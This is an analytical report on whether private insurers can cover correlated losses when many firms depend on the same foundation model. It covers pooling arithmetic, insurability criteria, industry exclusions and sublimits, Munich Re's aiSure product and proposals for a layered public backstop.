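# Shared AI Models and the Limits of Private Insurance: Correlated Failures as an Accumulation Risk

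## Why insurance depends on losses not happening together

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own products and processes. A few companies train the leading ones, and banks, hospitals, law firms and software makers pay for access. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 71% of respondents reported using generative AI in at least one business function, up from 33% in 2023. When a foundation model fails, it can fail for thousands of firms in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once.

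Some insurers already cover losses that AI causes. A single firm's mishap is fairly ordinary to insure, but a failure shared by many firms is harder. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the failure of a shared model is the clearest new problem in the set, because it can produce losses at many insurers at once. This worries an insurer more than one very large claim does.

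### Pooling and its limit

An insurer collects a premium from every customer and pays the few who suffer a loss. This works because of the law of large numbers, which makes the average loss over many customers much easier to predict than any one customer's loss. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) states that variance falls as the pool grows, provided the risks in the pool are independent of one another.

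A short formula shows what happens when they are not. Let s² be the variance of one policy's loss, a measure of how widely it swings around its average. Let r be the correlation between the losses of any two policies, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall in lockstep. The total loss on N policies contains N variance terms of size s² and N(N − 1) covariance terms of size r·s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average loss:

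s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

As the insurer adds policies, the part with N shrinks toward zero but the other part stays the same, so for any positive correlation the variance never falls below r·s².

In an example with invented numbers, an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. Expected claims are $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy. If losses are independent, the standard deviation of total claims is about $10 million, and total claims fall between $80 million and $120 million in roughly 19 years out of 20. If r, the correlation between claims on any two policies, is 0.05, the standard deviation is about $223 million, more than twice the expected claims.

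Selling more policies does not help much either when losses are correlated. With independent losses, going from 10,000 policies to a million cuts the standard deviation of the average loss per policy from about $1,000 to about $100. With r at 0.05, the same growth reduces it only from about $22,270 to about $22,250.

Much smaller correlations also raise the premiums an insurer needs. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) calculated what an insurer must charge for a portfolio of the same shape, 10,000 policies with a 1% chance of loss, to have a 99.5% chance of staying solvent. With independent losses, it must charge 1.26 times the expected loss. A correlation of 0.001 raises this to 1.85 times, and a correlation of 0.01 to 3.58 times. Few insurers could detect correlations that small in their claims records. The calculation is rough. It assumes that one year's premiums supply the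 whole reserve, which overstates the price, and that total claims follow a normal curve, which probably understates the worst years when losses share a cause.

### Capital, reinsurance and hurricanes

An insurer uses premiums to pay claims in an ordinary year. It also holds capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to pay claims that exceed what it expects in a bad year. Regulators set a minimum for this capital. The European Union's Solvency II rules, for example, aim to keep an insurer's yearly chance of insolvency at or below 0.5%. The independent portfolio above would need only about $26 million on top of expected claims to meet that standard.

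Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. A reinsurer pools the risks of many insurers, much as an insurer pools the risks of many firms. A major Florida hurricane and a major Japanese earthquake seldom strike in the same year, so the same capital can cover both.

Hurricanes strain insurance because they hit a whole region at once, and a severe one causes claims across normally unrelated kinds of insurance. Kousky and Cooke recount that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, claims came in for buildings, cargo, recreational boats, floating casinos and cars, and on workers' compensation, health and life policies. Repair costs also rose because so many people needed builders at once. An insurer that had treated those lines as independent would have badly underestimated its tail loss, a rare loss far larger than an ordinary year's claims.

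Aggregation also undermines reinsurance. Kousky and Cooke compared flood claims in randomly chosen pairs of US counties and found an average correlation of 0.04, with 91% of the pairs statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they compared the total claims of 100 counties with those of another 100, the average correlation was 0.23, and for groups of 500 it was 0.71. The correlation rises because noise particular to each county cancels out in the totals, while whatever the counties have in common remains.

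The same arithmetic applies to two insurers with N policies each. If every pair of policies has correlation r, within and between the two companies, their total claims have a correlation of Nr/[1 + (N − 1)r]. For 10,000 policies each and an r of just 0.001, that correlation is 0.91, so a reinsurer gains little diversification by covering both insurers. A reinsurer can diversify by covering homes in both Florida and Japan because their losses are almost uncorrelated, but losses at firms in the two places may be correlated if the firms run on the same foundation model.

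### One shared model in numbers

In a variation on the independent portfolio, also hypothetical, half of the 10,000 policyholders rely on one model. Each year there is a 1% chance that the model develops a fault serious enough to make 40% of those 5,000 firms claim their full limit. That would be 2,000 claims of $1 million each, or $2 billion, on top of the usual $100 million.

This event costs an average of $20 million a year, or $2,000 per policy. Covering that average would raise the price of a policy from $10,000 to $12,000. But the insurer needs the full $2 billion in the year of the fault, and because nobody knows which year that will be, it must have the money available every year. If investors want 8% a year for putting that much at risk, the capital costs $160 million a year. Expected loss and capital together come to $180 million a year, or $18,000 per policy on top of the basic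 $10,000. If the insurer charges only the firms that use the model, each pays an extra $36,000.

Summary statistics can hide the problem. The standard deviation of total claims in this portfolio is about $200 million, slightly less than in the earlier case with r at 0.05. An insurer that used this figure and assumed a normal distribution would prepare for claims of about $630 million at the 99.5% level, but the bad year costs $2.1 billion. If the yearly chance of the fault were 0.4% instead of 1%, a 99.5% solvency standard would not cover the event, and the insurer could comply without holding any capital for it.

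Reinsurance is the usual way to reduce the $160 million capital cost. Suppose a reinsurer holds one $2 billion fund to cover four unrelated perils of this size, each with a 1% yearly chance. Two or more of them strike in the same year about once in 1,700 years, a risk the reinsurer might accept. Each peril then accounts for a quarter of the capital cost, and the extra charge in the example drops from $18,000 per policy to $6,000. If the reinsurer instead covers four insurers whose customers all rely on the same model, a failure of that model would cause $8 billion of claims in one year, so pooling does not lower the capital cost.

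People who call such a loss uninsurable may mean that the claims exceed the resources of everyone who promised to cover them, or that an insurer could hold enough capital only by charging more than buyers will accept. The insurer in the example has the second problem. It can pay every claim if it raises the $2 billion, but it must find customers who will pay $28,000, before expenses, for a policy with an expected payout of $12,000.

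Economists tend to use the word in the second sense. Gollier (2001), in *Towards an Economic Theory of the Limits of Insurability*, calls a risk uninsurable when no transfer of it would benefit both buyer and seller. By this definition, a large risk can still be insurable, because people will also pay more to be rid of it. Gollier points out that a $100 billion earthquake in San Francisco would cost about $400 per US citizen if the whole country shared it. A risk can also be insured without a long claims record, as when Lloyd's of London insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster.

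In Gollier's account, losses that hit everyone together matter because shareholders cannot diversify them away. Shareholders ask for a higher return, the insurer passes the cost on, and customers respond by keeping part of the risk themselves. This explains partial cover better than it explains a complete lack of cover. Gollier explains the latter by the costs that each reinsurer in a chain adds, and by the difficulty of keeping large reserves inside a company, where idle cash can make managers less efficient and attract corporate raiders.

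Kousky and Cooke modeled homeowners who must insure fully or not at all. When the premium is 1.26 times the expected loss, insurance makes sense for those with between about 38% and 99% of their wealth at risk. At 1.85 times, the range narrows to between 76% and 98%, and at 3.58 times nobody buys. The example's $28,000 policy costs about 2.3 times its expected payout. These thresholds do not apply directly to firms, which differ from homeowners and can buy partial cover. But the model shows how a market can disappear even when every insurer in it is still able to pay claims.

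The remedies also differ. Cheaper capital or smaller policies can help when cover is too expensive, but a loss larger than the industry can pay for needs a backer with more money. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999) argue in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* that risks large enough to threaten reinsurers' own solvency must be passed to either broad securities markets or the government.

### Berliner's nine criteria

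Baruch Berliner published the standard checklist for insurability in 1982. Biener and colleagues set out its nine criteria and what each requires. The last column of the table below marks where correlation causes trouble.

| Criterion | Requirement | Strained by correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses are independent and predictable | Yes |
| Maximum possible loss | Manageable for the insurer | Yes |
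| Average loss per event | Moderate | Depends on what counts as an event |
| Loss exposure | Enough loss events each year | Little |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive | Indirectly |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs and is affordable | Yes |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Yes |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with social values | No |
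| Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover | No |

The strained criteria are connected. Once losses stop being independent, the worst year gets worse, the insurer needs more capital and the premium rises. The insurer can hold the premium down by offering lower limits or by capping its total exposure to any one model provider, but then some customers get less cover than they want. Average loss per event is ambiguous because the example can be correctly described as either 2,000 moderate claims or one $2 billion fault. Information is a problem because a firm may not know which model its suppliers use, and its insurer is even less likely to know. Jia and colleagues apply the nine criteria to generative AI and find the most serious difficulties among the actuarial criteria, which are the first five in the table.

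Correlated losses were a worry in cyber insurance well before foundation models, because firms run similar systems and so share their weaknesses. When Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber losses from a database covering 1971 to 2009, only 16.8% were linked to a loss at another firm. This is mildly reassuring about everyday claims, but it is weak evidence about rare, extreme losses, because a count of incidents treats a mass failure the same as a stolen laptop, and the data end long before firms began to share AI models.

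### How a foundation model becomes a common cause

An outage is the simplest case. When the provider's service stops, every firm without a substitute stops too. Their losses begin at the same moment and mostly end when service returns, so the size of the losses depends largely on how long the outage lasts. Jia and colleagues note that an interruption can also permanently destroy the progress of a long conversation or a half-finished piece of work, which makes it costlier than a pause in an ordinary IT service.

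After a faulty update, the service keeps running but behaves differently. A firm that tuned its instructions and checks to the old version may find that the new one misreads invoices or breaks a payment process. Firms that stayed on the old version are not affected, which is one reason only 40% of dependent firms claim in the example.

Security flaws affect firms less evenly. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, and a trick that works on one firm's system may work on many others built on the same model. Someone still has to carry out the attacks, though automation makes it easy to try them on all of these systems. Firms that gave the model little access to their data or payments have less to lose.

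Systematic errors in outputs are probably the hardest kind of failure for an insurer to anticipate. If a model applies a tax rule incorrectly, accountants at thousands of firms may receive the same wrong answer with no visible sign of a fault. The error can persist for months and lead to lawsuits years later, with claims under policies from several years. By then insurers may disagree about whether the claims count as one event or thousands, which affects how deductibles, limits and reinsurance apply.

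Finally, a model can become unavailable because its provider retires it, goes bankrupt or leaves a country, or because a government bans it or cuts off foreign users. Firms then have to rebuild their processes on another model, possibly at short notice and in competition with everyone else doing the same. The total economic loss could be very large. The insured loss, the part that policies pay, could be much smaller because many policies cover accidents and attacks but not a supplier's business decision or an act of government.

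## The case that private insurers cannot carry the largest losses

In the November 2025 Financial Times article *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, Kevin Kalinich, a senior executive at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one client. But he said they could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

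One claim of $2 billion and two thousand claims of $1 million each may cost the same in total. An insurer that sells one client a $2 billion policy knows the sum at stake when it signs, and it can share the policy with companies whose other business is unrelated to that client. The two thousand claims arise under policies that looked unrelated when they were sold. They fall on many insurers at once, and those insurers then turn to largely the same reinsurers.

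Insurers already limit how much cover they will sell to AI developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a press report that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI policies for other businesses provide at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Allen thinks accumulation is an important reason for the low limit on developers' cover. That is plausible, though a lack of claims data and a surge of lawsuits against developers would make insurers cautious anyway.

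### Why the usual ways of spreading risk fail

Insurers usually spread risk across places and industries, but this does not help when customers run functionally identical AI systems, as Si (2026) points out in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*. In a white paper, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re contrasted AI failures with natural catastrophes such as storms and earthquakes, which have fairly clear boundaries in space and time. A fault in a widely used model can spread quickly across sectors and countries, and existing methods struggle to model the accumulation of losses, according to Insurance Business in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

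Insurers also cannot easily count the customers that depend on one model, the way they can count the buildings they cover near a coast. CSIS, citing a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, notes that insurers collect little information on customers' AI use.

Other firms in the industry share Kalinich's concern, but not all go as far. Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, examined common foundation models and correlated model behavior in a joint report, *Ready or Not*, which Lockton describes as covering systemic risk among other topics. The insurer Chubb tells buyers in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that dependence on outside AI vendors is one of several mechanisms that together increase "severity, correlation and uncertainty". Swiss Re Institute, the reinsurer's research arm, warns about reliance on a few cloud and AI providers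 and about losses that could accumulate across cyber, liability and business interruption insurance, but this warning falls well short of calling the risk uninsurable. Aon returned to the subject in November 2026, warning of systemic losses from failures at major technology providers, according to Visavadia (2026) in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*.

Gallagher Re's advice also assumes that reinsurers will carry some of this risk. According to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, the firm recommends that they treat AI as a marketwide peril, improve their models of correlated loss and build aggregation limits. So the strongest version of the case concerns only the largest losses and is compatible with a healthy market for smaller ones.

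These companies have a financial interest in the matter. Brokers earn commissions on the insurance they place, so they gain little by calling a big new risk uninsurable. But they may gain from alarm that sends clients looking for advice and specialist cover, and Armilla sells such cover itself.

### What buyers might pay

Insurers could carry even a shared failure if customers were willing to pay enough to cover the cost of capital. The best evidence on demand is an October 2025 study by Jia and colleagues for the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. The association surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues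 call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution in interpreting it.

The 10% refers to a firm's whole insurance bill. In the earlier example of a shared fault, each firm that used the model had to pay an extra $36,000. That is a 9% rise for a firm that spends $400,000 a year on insurance and a 90% rise for one that spends $40,000. In the survey, fewer than 40% of the smallest firms were willing to pay even 10% more.

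Demand was also higher among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered severe failures with it. Jia and colleagues see a risk of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. The effect is worse than usual for a shared model, because nearly all the customers of an insurer that sells specialist AI cover may rely on one of the leading models. In the example, only half of the policyholders relied on one model.

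### Which conditions of insurability fail

Jia and colleagues apply Berliner's criteria to generative AI and identify three violations of insurability under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. Correlation is not one of the three. Berliner's list places independence under randomness, and Jia and colleagues note in their discussion that AI losses can spread quickly across policyholders and hit several kinds of insurance together. They call their ratings subjective and accept that others may draw the line between a difficulty and a violation elsewhere. They conclude that insuring these risks is possible but needs new products and better risk models.

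Leung and colleagues make a stronger claim about a narrower problem, the concentration of business users on a few foundation models. They condense Berliner's list into six criteria and find that this concentration meets two, partly meets one and fails three.

Failures meet the randomness condition, because nobody can predict when they will happen and customers do not choose them. Insurers can partly assess their probability from providers' status pages and accounts of past incidents, but serious failures are too rare to give reliable rates. Leung and colleagues also think moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care, is mostly absent because customers do not control the provider. This seems to understate the problem, because customers still decide whether to keep a second supplier or a manual fallback in case of a faulty update, and full insurance gives them less reason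 to pay for either.

"Shared AI Models and the Limits of Private Insurance" argues that losses from the failure of a shared model do not meet three criteria for insurability: independence, bounded loss and affordability. The losses are not independent because every firm that uses the model faces the conditions for a claim at the same time. They have no clear ceiling because the number of dependent firms is large and growing. The paper also argues that a premium covering the correlated maximum loss would exceed anything customers would plausibly pay. It treats independence and affordability as the binding constraints.

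The claim about independence is sound, even though a fault need not harm every user, but the claim about bounded loss is weaker, at least for insurers. The economic loss may have no obvious ceiling, but an insurer's loss cannot exceed the sum of its policy limits, which is $10 billion for 10,000 policies of $1 million each. However, insurers may not know which limits to add up, because many have silent AI exposure, meaning possible cover for AI losses under policies that don't expressly include or exclude them. According to a July 2026 industry report cited by CSIS, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent and unpriced.

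Affordability matters most, but Leung and colleagues give no figures for it. Their argument also sets too strict a test, because an insurer does not need to collect the maximum loss in premiums. It charges for the expected loss and the cost of capital, which in the earlier example came to $9 for each dollar of expected payout on the shared fault.

Customers pay much more per dollar of expected claims as the event becomes rarer. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.1% instead of 1% and the loss is still $2 billion. Expected claims fall to $2 million a year, but the capital still costs $160 million, so customers pay $81 for each dollar of expected claims. Few firms would knowingly pay that much. An insurer could charge far less by holding no capital for so rare an event, but then it could not pay claims when the event happened. This is the best argument that private insurers cannot cover losses beyond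 some point in the tail.

### Who else could carry the loss

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements that might make this risk easier to bear and rank them by how soon they expect each to form.

| Arrangement | Constraint it eases | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Provider indemnities | Uncertain legal costs of copyright and output claims | Providers refuse open-ended liability |
| Use of several providers | Independence | The second supplier may exist only on paper |
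| Captives and mutual pools | Affordability | Members need similar AI risks |
| Reinsurance pool | Independence and affordability across a portfolio | It is hard to define who belongs in the pool |
| Catastrophe bonds | Concentration of tail losses on insurers | There is no accepted trigger for payment |
| Public backstop | Affordability of the tail | No AI disaster has yet forced governments to act |

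OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise to pay certain intellectual property claims against their customers, but these indemnities are narrow. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability for most other losses at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $1 million could recover no more than $50,000 from OpenAI.

Using several providers is also possible now, and it makes losses more independent if the second provider can take over and does not share the first one's faults. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where providers differ. Gallagher Re has suggested that one reason is that developers tune their models to the same tests, which may make rival models more alike, according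 to *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* in Insurance Business.

A captive is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. In a mutual pool, several firms own the insurer together. Either can save money on small claims by paying routine AI losses from its own funds and buying outside cover for larger ones. But a shared failure produces the large claims, so the owners still need someone else to cover the largest losses. CSIS makes this point about the captives that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered. Those captives would protect the developers' finances without adding cover for anyone else.

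A reinsurance pool combines the resources of many insurers, so together they can pay larger losses. But Leung and colleagues probably overstate how much pooling spreads those losses across independent risks. As with the reinsurer in the earlier example, pooling adds little diversification if every member's customers use the same model, unless money also comes from outside the industry.

Catastrophe bonds bring in outside money. Investors put up a sum in advance and earn interest on it, but they lose some or all of it to the insurer if a specified event occurs. The bond's terms must define that event precisely, and for hurricanes they can use measured wind speed or central pressure. Leung and colleagues say AI has no equivalent, because the severity of a provider's outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match insurers' losses. A bond that pays when a model is offline for 24 hours would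 pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave thousands of accountants the wrong tax advice. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

Governments are the remaining option for covering the largest losses. The United Kingdom helped set up Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombings drove reinsurers away from terrorism cover, and the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Leung and colleagues doubt that a similar scheme for AI will appear soon, because no shared AI failure has yet caused losses large enough to force one. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits and shares liability for US nuclear accidents, is a partial counterexample, because Congress passed it when insurers would not cover commercial reactors on their own, rather than in response to a large loss.

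Leung and colleagues expect that in the near term insurers will set explicit sublimits for shared failures or exclude them, while some industries experiment with captives and mutual pools. They acknowledge that if a provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market, the correlation problem would be smaller than they think.

### The consequence for compulsory insurance

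Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and Turing Award winner, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. According to CSIS, he reasons that insurers would examine developers closely before covering them, which would push developers to invest more in safety.

A mandate cannot create cover that nobody will sell. If the law required developers to carry $20 billion of insurance and the market offered only $300 million, the requirement would amount to a ban. Lowering the requirement to $300 million would leave insurers with little financial reason to prevent larger losses. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but an insurer with a $300 million limit expects to pay only $300,000 of it. A safety measure that halves the chance prevents $10 million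 of expected harm a year but saves the insurer only $150,000. If the measure costs $1 million a year, the insurer cannot afford a premium discount large enough to pay for it.

A mandate would still give victims of smaller accidents a source of payment, and an audit that an insurer requires for a $300 million policy might also uncover a fault that could cause a $20 billion disaster. A developer with large assets also has reason to avoid losses above its policy limit, because it must pay them itself until it goes bankrupt. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Compulsory insurance helps least with losses that exceed the developer's cover and assets combined.

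Experience with cyber insurance also gives reason to doubt that insurers would police developers well. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced security requirements inconsistently. Requiring businesses that use AI to buy insurance would also create many more policies exposed to the same few models, adding to the accumulation that worries insurers.

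### A layered public backstop

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, but introduce it in stages so that better data can guide its design. Under the Act's nuclear scheme, each operator first carries a layer of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that layer covers, all operators then pay into a second layer. The federal government backs both layers.

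For AI, CSIS borrows rough figures from a July 2026 report by contributors from insurers, brokers, AI developers and other organizations. The figures are about $500 million for private retention and the low tens of billions for an industry fund. With a $20 billion fund, the government would pay $9.5 billion of a $30 billion disaster. CSIS considers the order of the layers more important than the exact amounts, because federal money should add to private capital rather than replace it.

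The nuclear model does not fit AI neatly. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors at known sites, all under one regulator. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and a single fault could harm firms across the economy. CSIS accepts that an AI scheme would need a new way to certify a disaster and to divide the costs. The second layer could be especially hard to adapt. A $20 billion fund shared among 100 reactors requires $200 million from each, but if five model providers shared it, each would owe $4 billion, including the one that had just caused the disaster. Contributions from insurers or large business users would spread the burden, but some of those firms would already be paying for the same event.

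The law would also have to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS points to the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which about $1.4 billion depended on whether an "act of war" exclusion applied. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

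The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard. If taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent them. The July 2026 report raises this concern about the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which it describes as a subsidy in practice. Leung and colleagues rate the public backstop highest for moral hazard among their six arrangements, and they call for deductibles, retained losses and rules against free-riding.

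Deductibles and retained losses are the usual way to keep a backstop from weakening incentives, and they work best against failures that private firms would largely pay for themselves. A developer that must bear the first $500 million has good reason to prevent any serious fault, and other contributors to the industry fund have reason to watch it closely. But once losses exceed the private layers, nobody in the industry saves money by reducing the excess. A developer without a backstop has a similarly weak incentive to limit losses greater than its assets, since it cannot lose more than it owns. The backstop therefore weakens incentives most where the private layers are small compared with what developers could otherwise pay.

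CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers proved able to manage AI risk, because the government would never have to pay. The government would avoid payouts, but if it charged no premium, it would still be subsidizing the firms it protects from the first day, because a guarantee is valuable to them even in years without a disaster.

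## The case that the risk can be insured within limits

An insurer can cover just part of a shared failure by setting policy limits, which cap what it pays however large the economic loss becomes. Insurers that sell AI cover therefore treat accumulation as a reason to choose those limits carefully.

The limit protects the insurer, but losses above it remain uninsured. A firm that loses $3 million and has $1 million of cover bears $2 million itself. If the loss is compensation owed to an injured customer and the firm cannot pay its share, the customer bears the shortfall.

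The cap can also be higher than the insurer thinks. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) warns of "unexpected limit stacking", because one AI failure can trigger several kinds of policy. A firm might claim for the same fault under its cyber, professional liability and directors' policies. If one insurer sold all three policies and each pays its full $1 million limit, 2,000 affected firms would cost it $6 billion instead of $2 billion. US general liability policies also usually pay legal defense costs on top of the limit.

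### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, insured its first AI risk in 2018 and its first language model in 2019. Its paper *Insuring Generative AI* warns that the market may concentrate on a few early models, with other developers building on top of them, and that an update to one of those models can make many applications worse. The paper adds that the prices of ordinary policies don't account for AI underperforming, "potentially even systematically".

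Munich Re's AI insurance product, aiSure, pays when a model falls short of an agreed standard. For example, a software vendor might promise that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Munich Re examines the model, estimates how often and by how much it will fall short, and bases the premium on that estimate. If the model catches less than 99%, Munich Re compensates the vendor's customers for their losses. Other versions cover firms that build their own models and firms that face discrimination lawsuits over AI decisions.

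Generative AI is harder to test because a request rarely has a single correct answer. Munich Re's solution is to tie the test to one specified task, restrict what users can ask, and define in advance what counts as a false or harmful output. The insurer pays only if the customer suffers damage and the model has missed its threshold.

These terms probably reduce accumulation, although Munich Re presents them mainly as a way to measure performance. Two firms may use the same foundation model for different tasks, and a fault that ruins tax advice could leave invoice processing above its performance threshold. Scattered errors within the agreed tolerance do not lead to claims.

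Munich Re asks for closer monitoring when an application depends on someone else's foundation model. If it expects or detects a significant decline in that model, it can pause the cover, adjust the threshold or change the fee. The power to pause limits accumulation most, because Munich Re could use it on every contract that depends on the declining model. It is also the most worrying term for customers, because their cover could stop just as a shared failure became likely.

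A pause works best against a gradual decline or an update announced in advance. A sudden outage leaves no time to pause, and a subtle error may cause months of losses before anyone notices. So aiSure is good evidence that an insurer can cover well-defined tasks performed by shared models, but weaker evidence that it could cover the losses across its whole portfolio if one of those models failed abruptly.

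### Accumulation now and later

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) makes the fullest argument for managing the risk. CSIS took its figures for a layered backstop from this report. The contributors include staff of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not all endorse every claim. One of them is Kevin Kalinich, the Aon executive who had warned about the cost of a provider's mistake. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market.

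Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk from AI to be "currently low or manageable through exclusions". They argue that most deployments are still narrow and the market is young. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. Developers also rebuild much of the technology every few months, so losses from a hidden flaw have less time to build up. But Trout and colleagues expect accumulation to grow quickly as firms give AI agents more important work, and they say over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers.

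Making the risk "manageable through exclusions" leaves part of it uninsured. The report recommends that insurers exclude "currently uninsurable accumulation risks", such as losses from failures of upstream model providers. An insurer that follows this advice can sell plenty of AI cover, but none of it will pay for the kind of loss Kalinich described.

Trout and colleagues regard exclusions and low limits as blunt tools that suit a new market but should give way to better ones. They think large companies could buy AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. They expect private insurers to manage catastrophes in the low tens of billions, with some strain. Like the pessimists, they expect insurers to offer almost no cover for the largest losses, those above $50 billion.

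### Limits per provider and per policy

An accumulation limit caps the total cover an insurer sells to customers who depend on one model provider. The insurer decides how much it can afford to lose in one event, say $400 million, and estimates what share of those customers would claim. If 40% would claim in full, it can sell them $1 billion of cover, such as 1,000 policies of $1 million each. It records which provider each customer uses, keeps a running total for each provider, and stops selling or buys reinsurance when a total reaches $1 billion.

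If 80% of the customers claim, rather than the estimated 40%, the insurer loses $800 million, twice what it planned for. A cautious insurer would assume that everyone claims and sell only 400 policies. Even an insurer that relies on the 40% estimate can accept only 1,000 of the 5,000 firms that use the single model in the earlier example, so the other 4,000 must find cover elsewhere.

Keeping the running total is difficult too, because insurers know little about how their customers use AI. Automated scans from outside a company's network can show that it uses Anthropic's Claude but cannot easily show what for, according to Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 paper from the risk-modeling company CyberCube. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could share usage data with insurers, much as some drivers let car insurers track their driving.

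A limit per provider also does not account for causes of loss that affect customers of several providers at once. Trout and colleagues point out that a single court ruling could expand liability for many firms that use AI, whichever model they chose.

An aggregate sublimit caps what each policy will pay over the year for one named cause, however many times that cause recurs. If a $200,000 sublimit applied to each of the 2,000 claims in the earlier example, the insurer would pay $400 million instead of $2 billion. Expected payouts on the fault would fall to $4 million a year and the cost of capital to $32 million. The extra charge would drop from $18,000 to $3,600 per policy.

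A sublimit makes cover affordable by reducing it, though, so each affected firm would still have to find $800,000 itself, or $1.6 billion among all of them. The price per dollar of expected payout would stay at $9, because the sublimit shrinks the payout and the capital in the same proportion.

### Exclusions and affirmative cover

An exclusion removes a cause of loss from a policy. Insurers are using exclusions to deal with silent AI exposure, which Trout and colleagues find mainly in cyber, professional and general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard US policy forms, released optional exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover when they arise from generative AI. Form CG 40 48 removes only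 personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with form PC 51380, which excludes almost any claim connected with the use, deployment or development of AI. The form is meant for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions. US regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote.

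A broad exclusion removes cover for the shared failure, but also for many ordinary losses. If one airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the loss has little to do with other firms, and an insurer can pool it with similar losses. Trout and colleagues therefore prefer a targeted exclusion for losses that come from the upstream foundation model, which would leave the customer covered for mistakes in its own system.

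Such an exclusion is hard to apply because, after a loss, the claims adjuster has to work out whether the foundation model or the customer's own software was at fault. That may mean running the same request on the foundation model alone, checking the data the customer used to adapt it, and reading the customer's standing instructions to the model. The adjuster can do none of this unless the customer kept good records, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to require such records. Berkley's wording avoids most of this work because, when a loss clearly involved AI, it hardly matters which part failed.

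Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify in advance when many claims count as one event, to avoid disputes later. A policy could state, for example, whether errors traceable to the same faulty dataset count together.

Cyber insurers have tended to clarify their policies. In May 2026, according to Insurance Times, Lloyd's of London's chief of market performance, Rachel Turk, said Lloyd's was working on wordings that would make clear what cyber products cover. Its partner in that work was the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses in the Lloyd's market. The association had already reviewed its model cyber clauses and concluded that AI is a kind of software and so falls within their definition of a computer system. Broad cyber cover is therefore likely to include AI failures, while cyber exclusions are likely to rule them out.

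Laux and colleagues expect insurers to exclude AI risks from standard property and liability policies, cover them explicitly in cyber and specialty policies, perhaps with sublimits, and consider selling separate AI policies. That would make accumulation easier to measure, because AI losses would fall under fewer types of policy. But it would also concentrate those losses in cyber insurance, where a shared model failure and a large cyberattack would draw on the same capital.

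Competition may weaken all of these tools. *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that Lloyd's describes the adequacy of cyber prices as "Marginal" and weakening rapidly. When prices are falling, an insurer that turns customers away or insists on a low sublimit can lose business to a rival that does neither.

### Five models instead of one

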